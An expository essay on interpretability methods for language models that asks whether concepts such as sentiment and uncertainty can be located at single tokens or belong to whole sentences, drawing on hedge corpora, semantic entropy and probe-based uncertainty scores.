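# Locating concepts in language models: single tokens or whole sentences

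## What does it mean to find a concept at a token?

Interpretability research examines what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In language models, much of this work looks for concepts. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a concept as a description, in terms a person can understand, of a pattern or property that a model has learned to represent. The definition is broad enough to cover both words that begin with "anti-" and legal terminology, and researchers have applied similar methods to sentiment, emotion and uncertainty.

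Researchers who report finding a concept in a language model usually give its position, such as a particular word or the end of the question, because the model has separate internal states for each token (a word or part of a word). But a sentence can convey disappointment or doubt without any single word expressing it, and it is then unclear what finding the concept at one token would mean.

### The grid of hidden states

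A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens and passes it through a stack of layers. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) explain in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* that some models have 30 layers or fewer and others 80 or more, and that every layer produces one vector per token, typically with several thousand entries. This vector is called the hidden state. The hidden states form a grid with one state, h(layer, position), in each cell, where the position is the token's place in the sequence. A ten-token sentence in a 32-layer model fills 320 cells.

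Information moves up through the layers at each position, and between positions through a mechanism called attention. In models that generate text, attention is causal, meaning that the hidden state at a position can depend only on its own token and earlier ones. In "the bank of the river" and "the bank of England", the hidden states at "bank" are identical in every layer because the two texts are the same up to that point. The model can represent the right sense of "bank" only at a later position, whereas a human reader can go back and revise a first impression.

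### Reading a state and changing it

Most methods treat a concept as a direction, a vector in the space of hidden states that stands for the concept. The usual way to find one is a linear probe, a small classifier that computes

score = w·h + b

where h is a hidden state, w a list of weights of the same length and b a constant. A researcher collects hidden states with known labels, from positive and negative film reviews for example, and a fitting procedure picks the w and b that best predict the labels. The weights w then give the direction.

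A difference-of-means direction, which is even simpler, is the average hidden state over examples with the concept minus the average over examples without it. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) computed both kinds of direction for sentiment in GPT-2 small, an early and very small model. The two were nearly identical in the model's first layer, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction.

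A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to express each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers don't choose a concept in advance, so the features have no labels. Feldhus and Kopf describe a common way to label them, in which another language model describes what the passages that most activate a feature have in common. SAEs are not necessarily better than probes. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which SAE features did not consistently beat simple linear baselines.

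Researchers also use directions to change what a model does. In steering, they add a direction to hidden states during a run and observe how the output changes. For example, *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) replaces each state h in a chosen span of tokens with h + λ‖h‖u, where u is a direction for some form of uncertainty, ‖h‖ is the length of the state and λ sets the strength of the steering. Patching, a related method, replaces a hidden state, or only its component along one direction, with the value from a run on a different text.

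A text of N tokens yields N hidden states per layer, but a label often applies to the whole text. Researchers therefore need a pooling rule to combine the states or scores of several tokens into one. They may take the average or the largest value, or keep only the state of the last token, which under causal attention can depend on every token in the text.

Papers commonly grade a score by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%. Braun and colleagues built an uncertainty score meant to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and it reached 71.1% on average. The length of the model's output alone reached 68.6%. When they compared only outputs of similar length, length fell to 52.4% and their own score lost 1.8 points. A score can therefore reach a respectable AUROC by measuring something quite different from the concept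 it is supposed to measure.

### Five questions inside "where is the concept?"

Someone who asks where the disappointment is in the sentence "The film was not as good as its reviews" could be asking any of five questions: which words give a reader evidence of it, where the model computes it, at which positions a probe can read it, at which positions changing it alters the output, or which unit of text the researcher labelled as disappointed. These questions can have different answers.

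A reader needs most of the sentence to recognize disappointment, because no single word means it. "Good" by itself is praise. A reader learns little from "not" without knowing its scope, the stretch of text to which it applies, and "reviews" matters because reviews raise expectations. Changing "good" to "bad" makes the sentence express relief, while "The reviews oversold it" replaces nearly every word and still expresses disappointment.

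To say where the model computes the concept, we have to specify a layer as well as a token. Because attention is causal, we can rule out some tokens without an experiment. In "not as good as its reviews", the hidden state at "good" can depend on "not as" but not on "its reviews". It can therefore represent at most that the film compares badly with something, since the sentence could still end "as the book". The whole comparison is available at "reviews" at the earliest.

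A single token position can represent the word alone in early layers and the word in its context in later ones, and the depth at which this changes has to be measured. Tigges and colleagues took 27 examples of negation, such as "Don't doubt it", and tracked the sentiment score at the negated word through GPT-2 small. Between the first and tenth layers, the score switched between positive and negative in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on how they had derived the sentiment direction. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found a similar pattern in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model. At the emotion word, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion gave similar scores in early layers, but by the late layers the score for the negated version had dropped to near zero.

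Another of their prompts shows the same shift across positions. A user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for more. Early layers showed no clear difference between the doses at the digit that varied. Late layers gave the dangerous dose a higher score for "terrified", with the largest gap at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. No layer could have represented an overdose at the digit, because "mg of Tylenol" comes after it.

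A model might also never compute disappointment in the film sentence at all, though a probe that finds nothing there does not prove this. Even when a probe does find a concept at a token, that is poor evidence that the model computed it there, because attention carries information forward and traces of earlier words persist at later positions. In the preprint *Copied, Mixed or Computed*, Merin (2026), an independent researcher, varied single tokens in arithmetic word problems and examined the last token of the prompt. Every varied token left a trace there, even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. By the same mechanism, a probe might detect disappointment several words after the film sentence.

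A concept might also be readable too early. A probe at "good" could beat guessing because texts that begin "The film was not as good" mostly go on to disappoint, in which case it would be predicting the rest of the text. A probe can also largely miss information that is present. Merin compared prompts that differed only in one digit of the question and could read that digit from the last token's state, with an average accuracy of 0.79 to 0.88 in three models and higher in a fourth. An ordinary probe, which has to work from one prompt at a time, reached only 0.12 to 0.27, where guessing gives 0.10.

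Even where a probe can read a concept, changing the hidden state may not alter the output. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts that asked for the capital of the country in which a named city lies, without naming the country. From layer 12 onwards, a probe could read the country at the last token with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00, but replacing the whole hidden state there with the one from another prompt did not change the answer. At the city's name, where a probe could also read the country, replacing only the country component redirected the answer in 79 percentage points more of the prompt pairs than a random replacement did.

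A probe can also find the wrong direction at the right position. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), large edits to the final prompt token along a direction that encoded a count left the answer unchanged at essentially every layer. Replacing that token's full state at the last layer with the state from another prompt produced the other prompt's answer in all 20 trials per model. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how fitting a probe can produce such a direction. They read people's birth years from Llama-2-7B at the last token of a name. The probe with no penalty on large weights had the smallest error on the names used for fitting, but swapping its component between two people brought the model's answer no closer to the other person's decade than making no edit. A penalized probe read the year less accurately, but swapping its component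 roughly halved the answer's distance from the other person's decade.

Tokens that a human reader wouldn't connect with a concept can also affect the output. Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, then asked how one of them felt about an invitation. Patching the phrases before the commas with values from the opposite story reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%, and patching only the two commas reduced it by 37%. The full stop in the film sentence may therefore affect what the model writes next as much as any of the words.

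The researcher also chooses the label, which is easy to forget once a probe has produced a map of scores. Hazenoot and colleagues used financial texts in which experts had labelled each whole sentence for whether it dealt with a topic such as corporate governance. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, one of the datasets that Tigges and colleagues used, has a human label for every phrase of every review, so "good" may be labelled positive inside a sentence labelled negative. If someone trains a probe on whole sentences labelled as disappointed and applies it at "good", the score measures how closely the state at "good" resembles the states from those sentences, though no annotator judged the word itself to be disappointed.

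Researchers often label a concept on one unit of text and read it at another. Sofroniew and colleagues had their model write stories about characters with a given emotion, averaged the hidden states in each story from the fiftieth token on, and subtracted the mean across emotions. They then read the resulting directions at single tokens, often the colon before the reply, so the method could equally be called token-level or passage-level.

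### Location against meaning

A reading at one token gives a location, but the probe may be responding to a word rather than the concept. A disappointment probe that responds to "not" would pass on the film sentence and fail on "The reviews oversold it". In the governance data of Hazenoot and colleagues, a classifier that used only the share of each sentence's tokens on a list of 16 terms found 7% of the governance sentences. A probe on Qwen-3-14B that took the largest value over all tokens found 69%.

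A reading over a span can hold across different wordings, but it doesn't show where in the span the concept is. A mean score of 0.75 over four tokens could come from one token at 3 and three at 0, or from four tokens at 0.75 each. A longer span also doesn't guarantee that the reading reflects more than vocabulary. On the same governance sentences, a classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs found 61%, not far short of the probe.

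Reading the last token seems to avoid the choice between a single token and the whole text, because that token has an exact position and the model's state there depends on everything before it. Braun and colleagues score every token of a model's reasoning for several forms of uncertainty, to map uncertainty across the reasoning. To score the whole answer, they measure how closely the state at the marker that ends the reasoning aligns with the directions for those forms, and multiply this by a measure averaged over all the reasoning tokens. The marker's position is exact, but it does not show where in the reasoning the doubt arose.

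Whether location and generality conflict is an empirical question. If a model gathers a sentence's meaning at a predictable position and later computation uses it there, researchers could read that meaning from a single token even when the sentence is reworded, and could intervene at the same token. If the meaning stays spread over the sentence, or appears at a different position each time, researchers have to give up some of one or the other. Uncertainty is a hard test because a text can be uncertain without containing a word that expresses uncertainty, and a model can be unsure without showing it at any one word.

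## Why might uncertainty belong to a sentence and not to one of its words?

Researchers use "uncertainty" for several things, and not all of them can be located in a text. Expressed uncertainty is doubt that the text conveys to a reader, as in "The bridge may be unsafe". Predictive entropy is how spread out a model's probabilities for the next token are, so it has a value at every position. Semantic entropy is how spread out the probabilities are over the meanings of possible answers, whatever their wording, so it has one value for the whole question.

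A model also has an internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of measuring it, both from earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues. In P(True), the model reads several of its own answers and judges whether the most likely one is true. The score is the probability it gives to "true". In P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", researchers train the model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly.

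Expressed doubt, entropy and a model's internal estimate of whether its answer is right can differ. A model that always answers "It may be Paris" expresses doubt although both entropies are zero. If asked for a prime number below 20, a model might answer 7, 11 or 13 with equal probability. Its semantic entropy is then high, but a good internal estimate of correctness would be high for all three answers. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat the same wrong answer in a confident tone, with almost no entropy of either kind. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy does not help with such errors.

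There is also some evidence that the internal estimate differs from the output probabilities. Braun and colleagues distinguish first-order uncertainty, which appears in the output probabilities, from second-order uncertainty, which a model can put into words. They cite work by Kumaran and colleagues in which verbalizable confidence predicted whether a model would decline to answer, independently of the confidence in its probabilities.

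### Cue words and their scope

Linguists call a word such as "may" or "possible" a hedge. *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) marks the hedges in a set of more than 20,000 sentences from radiology reports, biology abstracts and full biology papers. Between 13% and 19% of the sentences in each group contain at least one.

For every hedge, the annotators marked a cue and a scope. The cue is the smallest unit that expresses the doubt, usually one word, and the scope is the largest syntactic unit the cue applies to. In "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis", the cue is "raises the question of", because neither "raises" nor "question" is speculative alone. The scope is "raises the question of cystitis". The thickening is outside the scope, so a reader can take it as fact.

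A cue can also come after the words in its scope. In "Atelectasis in the right mid zone is, however, possible", where atelectasis is the collapse of part of a lung, the cue "possible" comes last and its scope is the whole sentence. In a language model with causal attention, the hidden state at "Atelectasis" therefore cannot depend on "possible", even though atelectasis is what is in doubt.

Some scopes have no clear boundary. "Mild viral or reactive airways disease is detected" does not make clear whether the disease is certainly mild. The guidelines required the wider scope in all such cases, so some boundaries in the corpus are set by convention.

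Two linguists annotated the texts independently, and a chief annotator resolved their disagreements. Vincze and colleagues measured agreement with F1, treating one linguist's marks as correct and scoring the other's against them. F1 combines precision (the share of marked items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that were marked). Out of 100, agreement on hedge cues was 84.0 in radiology reports, 79.1 in abstracts and 77.6 in full papers. Agreement on the exact scope was 81.9, 76.7 and 62.5. Inexperience explains some of the disagreement. Against the final labels for scope in full papers, one linguist scored 89.7 and the other, who had done little text analysis before, scored 66.7.

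Farkas, Vincze and colleagues (2010), in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*, report a competition in which 23 teams built systems to find hedges automatically. One task was to classify whole sentences as uncertain or factual, in biology papers and in Wikipedia. The other was to mark each cue in the biology papers together with its scope, and a system got credit only if the cue and both ends of the scope matched the annotation exactly. These were the best F1 scores:

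| | Biology papers | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain sentences | 86.4 | 60.2 |
| Exact cues | 81.3 | 36.5 |
| Exact cues with exact scopes | 57.3 | no scope annotation |

The two BioScope linguists reached only 62.5 on full papers, so the scope score may not be as poor as it looks. The comparison is rough, because the competition used new articles and also counted a wrong cue as an error. Finding a cue and finding its scope were partly separate skills. The team with the best scope score had a cue score of 76.7, while another team scored 80.9 on cues and only 44.4 on scopes.

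In Wikipedia articles, the annotators marked "weasel words", which include both ordinary hedges and vague attributions such as "some people claim". The best Wikipedia systems classified whole sentences, using the words in them. The best biology systems labelled tokens in sequence and classified a sentence as uncertain if they found a cue. Farkas and colleagues suggest that hedges in biology follow fairly simple patterns and that weasel words are more diverse. If so, whether it is better to detect expressed uncertainty by token or by sentence depends on the kind of text.

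Neither resource can show how much doubt occurs without a cue. In the competition, a sentence counted as uncertain only if an annotator had marked at least one cue in it. Vincze and colleagues note that questions inherently suggest uncertainty, but they marked a question only if it contained speculative language.

### Doubt without a cue, and cues without doubt

The sentence "Two inspectors reached opposite conclusions about the bridge" leaves the reader in doubt about the bridge, even though it contains none of the usual hedges and its writer is certain that the inspectors disagreed. Adding "opposite" to the list of cue words would catch this sentence, but it would also wrongly flag "The inspectors stood at opposite ends of the bridge". It would still miss "One inspector passed the bridge. The other closed it", where neither sentence leaves any doubt on its own. Braun and colleagues treat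 conflicting evidence as one of four kinds of uncertainty, along with ambiguity, incompleteness and a general kind.

A cue word can also occur where there is no doubt. "Wait" often marks the point where a language model backtracks in its reasoning, but "Please wait by the entrance" is just a request. Vincze and colleagues found many such cases. The verb "appear" describes an event in a sentence about fruit fly larvae that "appear" two days after their siblings, but it is a hedge in other sentences. "Or" marked speculation in 98.08% of its uses in the radiology reports but only 8.85% in the abstracts. A fixed list of cue words that included "or" would therefore work very well on radiology reports and fail on abstracts.

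In "There is no longer any doubt", negation reverses the uncertainty cue "doubt". Negation can also create doubt, as in the BioScope example "A small amount of adenopathy cannot be completely excluded", where "cannot" is part of the speculative cue. Vincze and colleagues conclude that the cue, its context and the syntax of the sentence together determine whether the sentence contains a hedge.

Misleading cues are a problem for word lists but not necessarily for token-level probes. "Please" comes before "wait", and "no longer" comes before "doubt", so the model could represent the right sense at the cue. In "Any doubt has gone", it could do so only at "gone", after the cue. The inspectors example is harder because it has no cue for the context to clarify.

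### Uncertainty about words and about facts

When a model is choosing an answer, its probabilities cover both what to say and how to say it. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy to separate the two, and Farquhar and colleagues later developed and tested it further. Entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as the probabilities spread out.

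Suppose we ask a model for the capital of France, and it has three possible answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy over these answers is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats, whatever they are. To compute semantic entropy, we proceed as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" is not a statement by itself, but as an answer to this question it entails "The capital is Paris", and the reverse also holds.
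3. Add up the probabilities within each group. If the model does not reveal its probabilities, use the share of sampled answers that fall into the group.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

If the three answers are "Paris", "It is Paris" and "The capital is Paris", they form one group with a probability of 1, and the semantic entropy is 0. If they are "Paris", "Lyon" and "Lille", there are three groups and the semantic entropy stays at 1.03. The table adds a case in which the answers differ only in their last word:

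| Answers, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Entropy at the first token | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris", "It is Paris", "The capital is Paris" | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0 |
| "Paris", "Lyon", "Lille" | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| "The capital is Paris", "The capital is Lyon", "The capital is Lille" | 0 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

The entropy at the first token is the same whether the model's uncertainty is between phrasings or between cities. If the model writes "It is Paris", predictive entropy is 1.03 at "It" and 0 at "Paris", because only one continuation is possible after "It" in this example. A token-by-token map would then show uncertainty at the pronoun, even though the model has no uncertainty about the answer. In the last row, the first token shows no uncertainty, although the model is uncertain about the city.

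Real cases often fall in between. Kuhn and colleagues give an example in which the answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Treating the two Paris answers as one meaning lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33.

Farquhar and colleagues tested how well such scores pick out wrong answers across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 69.1% for length-corrected entropy over wordings, 69.8% for P(True), and 68.7% for a classifier trained on the model's final hidden state. Semantic entropy cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently, so its higher AUROC suggests that many of these models' errors were arbitrary, changing from one sample to the next.

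The measure depends heavily on the grouping step. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The year alone does not entail the full date, so the method put the answers into different groups and wrongly counted the difference as uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues checked their own entailment classifier against 300 hand-labelled answers, and it classified equivalence correctly in 92.7% of cases on one question set and 95.5% on another.

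Researchers also disagree about what kind of uncertainty this is. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in what is being predicted, while epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classes semantic entropy as aleatoric and criticizes the original proposal for lacking a proper theoretical grounding. In *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026), Dentan, Canesse and colleagues measure contradictions between candidate tokens to isolate epistemic uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues do not separate the two kinds. The distinction matters for the prime-number question, where the answers differ in meaning even though the model may not lack any knowledge.

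Semantic entropy describes the range of answers a model could give to a question, so strictly it doesn't belong to a sentence either, and we cannot compute it from the one answer the model gave. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had to construct the questions. If they had regenerated each sentence of a biography, one version might have been about the person's family and the next about their profession, even if the model had no doubt about either. They therefore scored individual factual claims, which may be shorter than a sentence. They split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the score was the average semantic entropy over the questions.

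### Can a score for one word ignore wording?

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, tried to keep an uncertainty score for each word. They note that a model's uncertainty at a word can concern the kind of claim that comes next (such as a person's year of graduation or field of study), the choice of expression (such as "art" or "painting"), or the fact itself (such as whether the person studied painting, acting or sculpture). Only the last kind bears on whether the claim is true, and their measure, claim-conditioned probability, is meant to isolate it.

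The method takes the likeliest words at a position, usually ten including the one the model wrote, and substitutes each into the text up to that point. A classifier then compares each variant with the original. If the variant entails the original, the method counts the two words as having the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the word states a different fact of the same kind. If the relation is neutral, the word would have begun a different kind of claim, and the method leaves it out. The score is

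CCP = (probability of the words that entail) / (probability of the words that entail or contradict)

Function words such as "the" always get a score of 1. To score a whole claim, Fadeeva and colleagues multiply the scores of its words and subtract the product from 1, so a higher result means more uncertainty.

Suppose the model has written "Paris" with a probability of 0.5 and the alternatives were "It" and "The". A good classifier would label both alternatives neutral, so the claim-conditioned probability would be 0.5/0.5 = 1, which indicates no uncertainty about the fact. If the alternatives were "Lyon" and "Lille", both would contradict "Paris", and the claim-conditioned probability would be 0.5/1 = 0.5. The measure can therefore distinguish two cases that have the same entropy at that token.

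However, the method compares texts only up to the word in question, so its score can miss a disagreement that appears several words into the other answer. Suppose a model answers "Paris" half the time and "It is Lyon" the other half. At "Paris" the alternative is "It", which is still neutral, so the score is again a perfect 1. But the model is evenly split between two cities, with a semantic entropy of 0.69.

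Fadeeva and colleagues tested claim-conditioned probability on English biographies, using an automatic checker with access to Wikipedia to label each claim as supported or not. The method reached an AUROC of 66% for Mistral 7b, compared with 60% for token entropy, and 71% for Jais 13b, compared with 64% for the next best method. For GPT-3.5-turbo it reached only 58%, against 54%. On 100 claims by Vicuna 13b that people had checked, it reached 78%, compared with 69% for token entropy.

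Fadeeva and colleagues also varied how much text the classifier received. Even this word-level score worked best when the classifier had the preceding part of the claim as context. AUROC fell by 2 points when the classifier received the word alone and by more than 7 when it received the whole preceding part of the sentence. They suggest that noun or verb phrases might be a better basic unit than tokens.

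Dentan and colleagues retested the method on 16 models and four European languages. It still had the best overall AUROC. But in the range where it caught no more than a fifth of the false claims, its average precision was only 69%, so about three in ten of its most confident warnings were false alarms. Their own method, which treats two tokens as contradictory if they tend to have the same neighbours in Wikipedia, reached 78% in that range.

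### The argument against locating uncertainty at a word

The argument that uncertainty belongs to a sentence or a longer span, and not to one word, has three premises. The word that signals a doubt is often different from the words that are in doubt. People can express the same doubt in many ways that share no telltale word. And doubt can arise from a conflict between distant parts of a text, each of which is certain by itself. If these premises hold, a score at one token detects at best a symptom of the uncertainty.

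BioScope supports the premise about scope, since its annotators had to mark the doubtful stretch of text separately from the cue. But they could usually mark the cue too. In "Atelectasis in the right mid zone is, however, possible", the cue is the word "possible" and its scope is the whole sentence. Scope therefore gives us a reason to say whether we are locating the cue or the text it covers, but it doesn't show that uncertainty can't be located at a single word.

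"Nobody knows whether the bridge is safe", "The bridge may be unsafe" and "The jury is still out on the bridge" share no word that expresses doubt, so no fixed list of cue words can cover every way of expressing it. The doubt in each sentence could still have its own position, and a probe might detect the concept at all of these positions.

Conflicting evidence is the hardest case for the view that uncertainty belongs to single words. In "One inspector passed the bridge. The other closed it", removing either sentence removes the doubt, so the doubt depends on both. If the two findings are ten pages apart, even a paragraph is too small a unit. Still, someone reading in order becomes unsure at "closed", and a model could begin to represent the conflict there too. The evidence for the doubt is spread across the text, but only experiments on hidden states can show whether the model's representation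 of the doubt is also spread out.

The argument is also much weaker when one slot decides the answer, such as a date or a name. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, sometimes gave the correct "KRAS G12C" and sometimes "KRAS G12D", so all the uncertainty that matters is in the last letter. In an example from Dentan and colleagues, a model writing a price has written "$1," and splits its probability between "699" and "499", which contradict each other. After "$1,699 with", it splits its probability between "an" and "the", which doesn't affect the facts. In the last row of the Paris table, the entropy at the city's name is 1.03 nats, exactly the semantic entropy of the question.

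In such cases a token-level measure can give both the amount of uncertainty and its place, but the place depends on the wording. If the model begins with "Paris is the capital", the deciding slot moves to the first token. If it writes "the city on the Seine, Paris", the word "Seine" already settles the answer, and the entropy at "Paris" may be close to zero. Researchers therefore have to test whether entropy peaks at the deciding slot in a model's actual answers.

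## At which tokens can a model's own uncertainty be read?

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a model's output. The hidden states may also carry information about the model's uncertainty, and in 2024 two groups of researchers looked for this information at particular token positions.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from a single hidden state instead of from several sampled answers to each question. They compared probes at the last token of the input, just before the model starts to answer, with probes at the last token of the answer, just before the end-of-text marker.

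The earlier position, at the end of the input, takes less compute to probe because the model doesn't have to write anything. It also suits the label, which applies to the whole question, because the model's state at that point can depend on the full question but not on any answer. If a probe succeeds there, then before writing any answer, the model represents something about how its answers would vary.

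Orgad and colleagues, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), found that signs of a wrong answer were strongest at the exact answer tokens, such as "Paris" in "The capital is Paris, on the Seine". To read these signs, a researcher first has to find the answer within the response, which is easy for a name or a date but much harder for an explanation.

These two findings are compatible because one probe predicted semantic entropy and the other predicted errors. Semantic entropy cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently, whereas a good error probe would. The best token position for predicting semantic entropy may therefore not be the best for predicting errors.

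A probe at a fixed position can also learn patterns specific to one benchmark. Braun and colleagues trained linear probes on the state at the marker that ends a model's reasoning, using labels for right and wrong answers. On new questions from the same benchmark, the probes had an average AUROC between 75% and 81%, depending on the model. On three other benchmarks, the average fell to between 62% and 66%. This drop doesn't show how well the probes of Kossen and colleagues transfer, because those are trained on semantic entropy, which they argue is a better target than correctness. But it means that a high AUROC at one position is weak evidence that uncertainty in general can be read there.

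### Building uncertainty directions from words

Braun and colleagues' method, U-Space, starts from two published word lists and uses no labels for right and wrong answers. One list has 61 words that express uncertainty, and the other has 348 that express certainty. A separate language model sorted both lists into the method's four categories: ambiguity (for example, "unclear"), incompleteness ("unknown"), conflicting evidence ("contradictory") and general uncertainty ("doubtful"). Braun and colleagues then dropped every word that the model under study splits into several tokens. For Gemma 4, this left 12 to 15 uncertainty words and 74 to 95 certainty words in each category.

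Next, we find a direction for each word. A model's output layer has a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and a token's score depends on how well its vector matches the hidden state in the final layer. These vectors don't apply directly to earlier layers, where the states have a different form. To translate them, we need to know how a small change to a state in an earlier layer affects the final layer.

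A Jacobian is a table of such effects. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final-layer state changes when one number in the earlier state changes. The table differs from text to text, so Braun and colleagues use a method by Gurnee and colleagues that averages it over ordinary prose and over many positions. The direction for a word is then

g = Jᵀv

where v is the word's output vector, J is the averaged Jacobian and ᵀ means that its rows and columns are swapped. A small step along g raises the word's score, on average, at the same position or at later ones. A state can therefore point towards "unclear" although the word does not come next, or never comes at all.

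For each category, Braun and colleagues subtract the average direction of the certainty words from the average direction of the uncertainty words, which removes what the two groups have in common. Finally, they make the four resulting directions perpendicular to each other.

### From four numbers per token to one score

The method takes the hidden states from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. It scales each hidden state to length 1 and projects it onto the four directions, which gives four numbers per token, a₁ to a₄. A positive number means the state leans towards doubt of that kind, and a negative number means it leans towards certainty. Over a whole response, these numbers form a map with one row per category and one column per token.

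To combine the four numbers into one, the method first rescales them so that their squares add up to 4:

x = 2a / ‖a‖

It then replaces each x with ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive, and takes the length of the resulting vector. Braun and colleagues call this the cone alignment. Because no category can contribute a negative amount, certainty of one kind doesn't cancel doubt of another. The table works through three cases, with the shares calculated by dividing each positive value by the sum of all four:

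| How the state leans | Rescaled values | Cone alignment | Category shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards doubt in all four categories | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.63 | 25% each |
| Towards ambiguity only | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2.44 | 51% ambiguity, 16% for each other category |
| Towards certainty in all four categories | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 0.63 | 25% each |

The first and last rows have the same shares although the states lean in opposite directions. As Braun and colleagues acknowledge, the shares measure the mix of uncertainty, not its amount. The cone alignment separates the two rows, but rescaling discards the strength of the projection, so a state with a weak component along these directions gets the same value as one with a strong component in the same proportions.

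The score for a whole response is

S = cone alignment at the end-of-reasoning marker × mean predictive entropy over the reasoning

The overall score thus comes from one summary position and an average, and the token map plays no part in it.

### How much of the score is length?

Braun and colleagues tested the score on three reasoning models with about 24 to 31 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics and graduate-level subjects. The score averaged an AUROC of 71.1%, compared with 67.3% for mean predictive entropy and 67.8% for semantic entropy, which required ten extra answers per question.

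Length alone, at 68.6%, beat both entropies. Models tend to write more when they are getting a question wrong. The median wrong response was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. Braun and colleagues therefore sorted the responses into ten groups by length, computed the AUROC within each group, and averaged the results. These are the length-controlled values, in per cent:

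| | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 52.1 | 52.7 | 52.3 |
| Mean predictive entropy | 66.1 | 68.9 | 62.6 |
| Semantic entropy | 65.8 | 68.6 | 63.5 |
| Cone alignment at the marker | 66.3 | 66.7 | 67.6 |
| Full score | 68.4 | 71.0 | 68.3 |

With length controlled, the full score is still the best on every model. The state at the marker alone does about as well as the entropy of the entire trace, and combining them helps, so they don't carry quite the same information. Without length control, combining them doesn't always help. On Magistral 1.1, the cone alignment alone reached 68.5%, while the full score reached 65.7%.

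In a second test of length, Braun and colleagues took 24 short factual questions, kept each question and answer fixed, and filled the reasoning with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on). Mean predictive entropy fell towards the low entropy of the counting tokens, because the average includes them. The cone alignment changed modestly and then levelled off. Irrelevant text therefore affects a reading at one summary position less than it affects an average, at least for easy questions whose answer is already settled.

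### Reading doubt where no word expresses it

U-Space starts from a list of uncertainty words but can use information that those words don't supply. Braun and colleagues compared its full score with a count of how many different listed words appeared in each trace. Under length control, the count had an AUROC of only 52.1% on Gemma 4, compared with 68.4% for the full score. On the 77% of Gemma 4 traces that contained none of the words, the full score reached 68.6%, although those traces might still contain phrases such as "let me check that again".

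When the averaged Jacobian was used to translate the state at the marker into vocabulary, an uncertainty word appeared among the 15 most strongly favoured tokens in at most 0.1% of traces. The uncertainty can be read as a direction, but it is far from the dominant content of the state.

Doubt is hardest to locate when it arises from a conflict between two statements that are each certain. Braun and colleagues studied this case in a smaller experiment, using twelve pairs of prompts without uncertainty words. In one prompt, a ledger gives an account's opening balance as £4,200 and an audited statement gives it as £3,900. In its partner, the two figures agree. For each pair, they took the model's state at Qwen3.5's end-of-reasoning marker and subtracted the state for the consistent prompt from the state for the conflicting one. They then averaged the differences to get a single direction. Of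 all the tokens in the model's vocabulary, "controversial" matched this direction second best and "contentious" fourth best.

For pairs with an ambiguous reference, "ambiguous" was the second-best match out of 248,320 tokens. For implausible claims, such as that a kitten weighs 9 kilograms, Braun and colleagues read the last token of the prompt instead, and the best match was "dubious". The best matches for random directions were much weaker and formed no interpretable vocabulary.

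The evidence for a doubt can therefore lie in several sentences while the model represents the doubt at one later position. But averaging over twelve pairs suppresses whatever the pairs don't share, so the experiment doesn't establish that a probe could detect the conflict in an individual text. It also doesn't establish that the conflict first appears at the end-of-reasoning marker.

### Does the token map match a reader's judgement?

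Braun and colleagues illustrate the token map with individual responses from Qwen3.5. They asked it whether Hamlet was left-handed and whether he loved Ophelia. Incompleteness has the largest share while the model explains that Shakespeare never specifies which hand Hamlet used. The largest share then shifts to ambiguity at "play", to conflicting evidence as the model compares Hamlet's love with his cruelty, and to general uncertainty at the final "her".

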